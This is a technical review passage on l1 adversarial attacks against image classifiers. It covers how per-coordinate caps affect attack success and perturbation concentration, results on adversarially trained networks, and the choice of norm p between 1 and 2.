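The main tests used six networks that had not been adversarially trained. The budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. For each network and attack, Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. The table gives this cap, followed by the success rates without and with it.

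| Network | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 (96.0%, 92.7%) | 32/255 (90.8%, 88.6%) | 16/255 (96.0%, 92.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 (96.9%, 93.0%) | 32/255 (89.3%, 88.1%) | 16/255 (96.4%, 95.0%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 (97.5%, 93.9%) | 32/255 (93.3%, 91.8%) | 8/255 (96.2%, 92.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255 (97.4%, 98.3%) | 8/255 (91.4%, 87.3%) | 2/255 (92.2%, 89.9%) |
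| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 (89.0%, 85.0%) | 8/255 (86.3%, 83.4%) | 8/255 (89.7%, 88.8%) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 (63.5%, 67.3%) | 8/255 (71.1%, 68.3%) | 16/255 (76.0%, 74.0%) |

At the 18 caps, all 32/255 or lower, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. The typical largest change to any one coordinate fell by a median of 80%, and effective support rose by a median of 177%.

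The 97% is unsurprising because the selection rule guarantees at least 95%. The cap also directly causes part of the fall in the largest change and part of the rise in effective support. The main finding is that the caps could be tight, with a median of 8/255. The median is the same if the attacks only have to keep 90% of their success, but it rises to 32/255 if they have to keep 99%, so large changes do help on a few images.

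These networks are easy to attack, since most of the uncapped attacks succeed on around 90% of images or more with budgets a third of the customary 12 and 60. Many images probably have a wide range of successful perturbations, so plenty remain when a cap rules out the concentrated ones. Results at half the budget fit this explanation, because doubling that budget allowed a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 cases and never required a looser one.

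SLIDE's results also make the cap look slightly better than it is, because the uncapped runs used the original projection, which wastes some of the budget at the edges of the image box, while the capped runs used the exact projection. The results come from a new preprint, and no other group seems to have repeated or responded to them yet.

### Redistributing the change

A capped attack might produce less concentrated perturbations because it uses less of its budget. To test this, Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and gave an uncapped attack that norm as its budget on the same image. The table shows the medians for both kinds of perturbation.

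| Images and attack | Cap | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1-APGD | 16/255 | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 32/255 | 0.285 | 0.126 | 38 | 55 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 8/255 | 0.154 | 0.031 | 502 | 981 |

The difference remains when both perturbations have the same total change. On CIFAR-10, the 31 coordinates that ℓ1-APGD changed most accounted for 73% of the total change without the cap and 48% with it. Even the uncapped perturbations are far from the corners of the allowed set, where a budget of 4 could be concentrated in as few as four coordinates.

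Another test shows that the attacks succeed far more often when the cap is enforced while they run than when it is applied afterward. Shirian and colleagues ran the attacks without a cap on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, then clipped each coordinate's change to at most 16/255. ℓ1-APGD's success rate was 46.7% after this clipping, compared with 92.2% when the cap was enforced from the start. For FMN, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%.

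FMN is a minimum-norm attack, so it stops just past the decision boundary, and removing almost any part of the perturbation can move the image back across it. This, rather than large changes as such, probably explains most of FMN's larger gap. ℓ1-APGD uses its full budget to keep raising the loss and often ends well past the boundary, so its gap of 45 points is a better guide to the effect of clipping. In many of these cases, it would be wrong to conclude from clipping a finished ℓ1 perturbation that the attack needed its large changes.

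Capped perturbations may also be harder to see. Shirian and colleagues compared clean and attacked ImageNet images with LPIPS and DISTS, two measures that use neural networks to estimate how different two images look. With ResNet-50 and the caps from the main table, the median distances fell as follows:

| Attack | Cap | Fall in LPIPS | Fall in DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 68% | 62% |
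| SLIDE | 8/255 | 26% | 18% |
| FMN | 8/255 | 38% | 33% |

The distances also fell when the comparison included only images on which both versions of the attack succeeded. But the choice of attack matters as much as the cap. FMN without a cap had a median LPIPS of 0.0041, lower than the 0.0049 for ℓ1-APGD with a cap, presumably because FMN makes smaller perturbations overall. Across all the successful attacks, the largest change correlated only moderately with the two distances (0.34 for LPIPS and 0.42 for DISTS), and effective support barely correlated with either. Nobody has yet asked people whether they notice the difference.

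### Why a tighter cap can raise success

On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack failed to find some successful perturbations.

Shirian and colleagues checked this explanation on 700 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, where the cap of 64/255 had a smaller advantage. They ran ℓ1-APGD five times on each image and kept the perturbation with the highest loss.

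| Search | No cap | Cap of 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD, one run | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| ℓ1-APGD, best of five | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| FMN, 500 steps | 90.3% | 95.0% |

More searching only halved ℓ1-APGD's gap. After five runs, the capped attack had succeeded on 18 images where the uncapped one failed, and the uncapped attack had succeeded on four where the capped one failed.

The cap may help because it keeps the search in a region where the gradient is more reliable. If the ℓ1 budget is B and no coordinate changes by more than c, the ℓ2 length of a perturbation is at most √(B·c). For B = 20, this limit is 4.5 without a cap, 1.6 with a cap of 32/255, and 0.56 with a cap of 4/255. A cap also forces the attack to use many coordinates early, so a poor first choice matters less. Shirian and colleagues did not test either mechanism directly.

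The missed perturbations make some of the retention figures too high. For ViT-B/16, the success rate of ℓ1-APGD with a cap of 4/255 was 106% of its uncapped rate. But the true uncapped rate must be at least 78.8%, and the capped rate is only 85% of that, which would fail the 95% test.

The uncapped results are more reliable on CIFAR-10. On 1,000 images, ℓ1-AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% and ℓ1-APGD alone on 96.2%. On a larger set, ℓ1-APGD with five restarts succeeded on 98.1% without a cap and 93.9% with changes to each coordinate capped at 16/255, so it kept 95.8% of its uncapped success rate.

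### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarially trained networks gave much less uniform results. The table shows the tightest cap that kept 95% of uncapped success, with the same budgets as before. Croce and Hein trained the first network with ℓ1-APGD, and the second is the MSD network of Maini and colleagues.

| Images | Trained against | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
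| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | no cap tight enough to matter | 64/255 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | no cap tight enough to matter | 4/255 |

For the two ℓ∞-trained networks, even the loosest cap reduced the number of successful ℓ1-APGD attacks by more than 5%. This is probably because ℓ∞ training already trains the network against small changes to every coordinate. Any perturbation that changes no coordinate by more than 8/255 lies inside the usual ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10, so an ℓ1 attacker is left mostly with the large changes that the cap forbids.

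SLIDE's cap of 4/255 on the robust ImageNet network seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence about the network because SLIDE succeeded on few images, presumably the easiest ones. It succeeded on 44 of the 731 images (6.0%), while ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 20.8%.

The result for the ℓ1-trained network also depends on few images. With a budget of 4, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on only 8.65% of the 8,706 images without a cap and 8.35% with a cap of 32/255, a difference of about 26 images.

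A companion preprint by two of the same researchers, *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), gives stronger evidence that ℓ∞-trained networks are vulnerable mainly to large changes. They attacked robust networks with an average change of up to 4/255 per coordinate, which on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ1 budget of about 48. They also capped the change to each pixel's colour values at a randomly drawn level, usually near 12/255. In a side comparison, they ran ℓ1-APGD both with these limits and with the usual budget of 12 and no cap.

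| CIFAR network | Budget 12, no cap | Budget about 48, capped |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 84.0% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 88.9% | 49.2% |

Attack success fell under the cap even though the budget was four times larger. Shirian and Vadaei warn against attributing the fall to the cap, because the budget changed too. But a larger budget only gives the attacker more options, so it cannot by itself explain a fall. Either the cap ruled out most of the successful perturbations, or the adapted attack searched badly under it. On ImageNet, success rose from 44.5% to 69.0%, but the budget also grew from 60 to about 2,360, so the rise is weak evidence of the cap's effect.

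An attack may tolerate a cap only because it rarely makes large changes to single coordinates, as the same preprint illustrates. Shirian and Vadaei's own attack succeeded on 18.0% of the CIFAR-10 images with or without the cap. It takes small steps of similar size on many coordinates, so it rarely builds up a large change. With a quarter of the budget and no cap, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 84.0%.

Their attack was mainly meant to test whether the division of the budget still matters when no coordinate can change much. It adds a term to the loss that rewards changes where the clean image's gradient is steep and penalises changes elsewhere. Across ten robust networks, this raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three attacks that spread their changes almost evenly. The share of the total change in the steepest tenth of the image rose from about 11% to between 19%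 and 30%. On one group of CIFAR-10 images, the success rate rose from 10.2% to 19.6% with the real map of steep locations, and to 14.2% with a randomly shuffled map. The adapted ℓ1-APGD was still stronger under the same cap, with a success rate of 32.6% against 18.0% on WRN-94-16.

### Raising p from 1 to 2

Raising p discourages large changes to single coordinates, but less strictly than a cap does. Doubling the change to one coordinate doubles its contribution to the sum |δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ at p = 1, but multiplies it by about 2.8 at p = 1.5 and by 4 at p = 2. Duhme and colleagues measured how the choice of p affects the shape of successful perturbations. They tested five convolutional and four transformer-based network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of German traffic signs.

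Equal values of ε aren't comparable across norms, so Duhme and colleagues chose ε separately for each network, dataset and p so that each attack cut accuracy to a third of its clean value. A network with 90% clean accuracy, for example, would have 30% left after every attack. This makes the attacks about equally effective, but their perturbations differ in size.

They measured how unevenly a perturbation divides its change with two scores. The Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, sorts the N absolute changes from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N:

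Gini = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (cₖ/‖c‖₁) · (N − k + ½)/N

The Hoyer measure compares two norms:

Hoyer = (√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

Since ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the effective support, the Hoyer measure is effective support on another scale. For Shirian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 perturbations, effective supports of 37 and 90 correspond to Hoyer values of about 0.91 and 0.84. Four coordinates are enough to show how the two scores behave:

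| Absolute changes | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Three further scores measure smoothness, or how similar the changes to neighbouring pixels are. Two measure how much the perturbation changes as it is blurred more and more strongly, with a Gaussian filter or by removing high frequencies. The third measures how well each pixel's change can be predicted from its neighbours by extending their local slopes. A smooth perturbation changes little under blurring and is easy to predict.

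As defined, these three scores also depend on a perturbation's size, because doubling every change doubles the error. Concentrated perturbations tend to have a larger ℓ2 norm for the same effect, so perturbations at higher p may score as smoother partly because they are smaller.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Concentration generally fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but had a peak near 1.3. To balance the two, Duhme and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 over the tested values of p, then chose the p for which the lower of the two scores was highest. For example, if p = 1.1 scored 0.9 for concentration and 0.2 for smoothness, and p = 1.4 scored 0.7 and 0.6, they would choose 1.4. The chosen values clustered near 1.3 for convolutional networks and were mostly 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers.

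Duhme and colleagues conclude that the usual choices of 1 and 2 are generally suboptimal, but their selection rule makes this almost inevitable. After rescaling, any p at which one score is at its lowest gets a zero. Smoothness is lowest near p = 1 and concentration near p = 2, so both values do badly however small the actual differences are. The range from 1.3 to 1.5 is more informative, but it depends on giving all five scores the same scale. Boreiko and colleagues' user study, which favoured p = 1.5, gives some independent support, although it concerned images meant to explain a classifier's decisions. Duhme and colleagues' paper also seems to have no published reply.

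Duhme and colleagues found a marked jump in the sparsity of perturbations between p = 1, where they used ℓ1-APGD, and p = 1.01, where they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe. The jump is far too large for such a small change in the norm. They describe the ℓ1-APGD perturbations as more sparse than those at p = 1.01 in one place and less sparse in another. Their count of changed pixels supports "less sparse" for most networks.

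They give the change of algorithm as the main reason why concentration peaks near 1.3 instead of at 1. This can explain a low value at p = 1, but not why concentration is lower just above 1 than at 1.3, since Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced both results. Auto-Frank-Wolfe may work less well near 1, where its steps depend on a few of the steepest slopes. If so, it would need a larger ε to reach the same accuracy, and the larger budget could spread the perturbation over more coordinates.

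After Duhme and colleagues adversarially retrained their networks on attacks with p drawn at random between 1 and 2, successful attacks with p near 1 had to change almost every pixel on some networks. They infer that such training protects best against sparse perturbations. The number of changed pixels may have risen partly because fooling a more robust network takes a larger ε, and the count includes even the tiniest changes. Still, the shift towards dense attacks fits Shirian and colleagues' tests, in which training on dense ℓ∞ perturbations left networks vulnerable mainly to concentrated ones.
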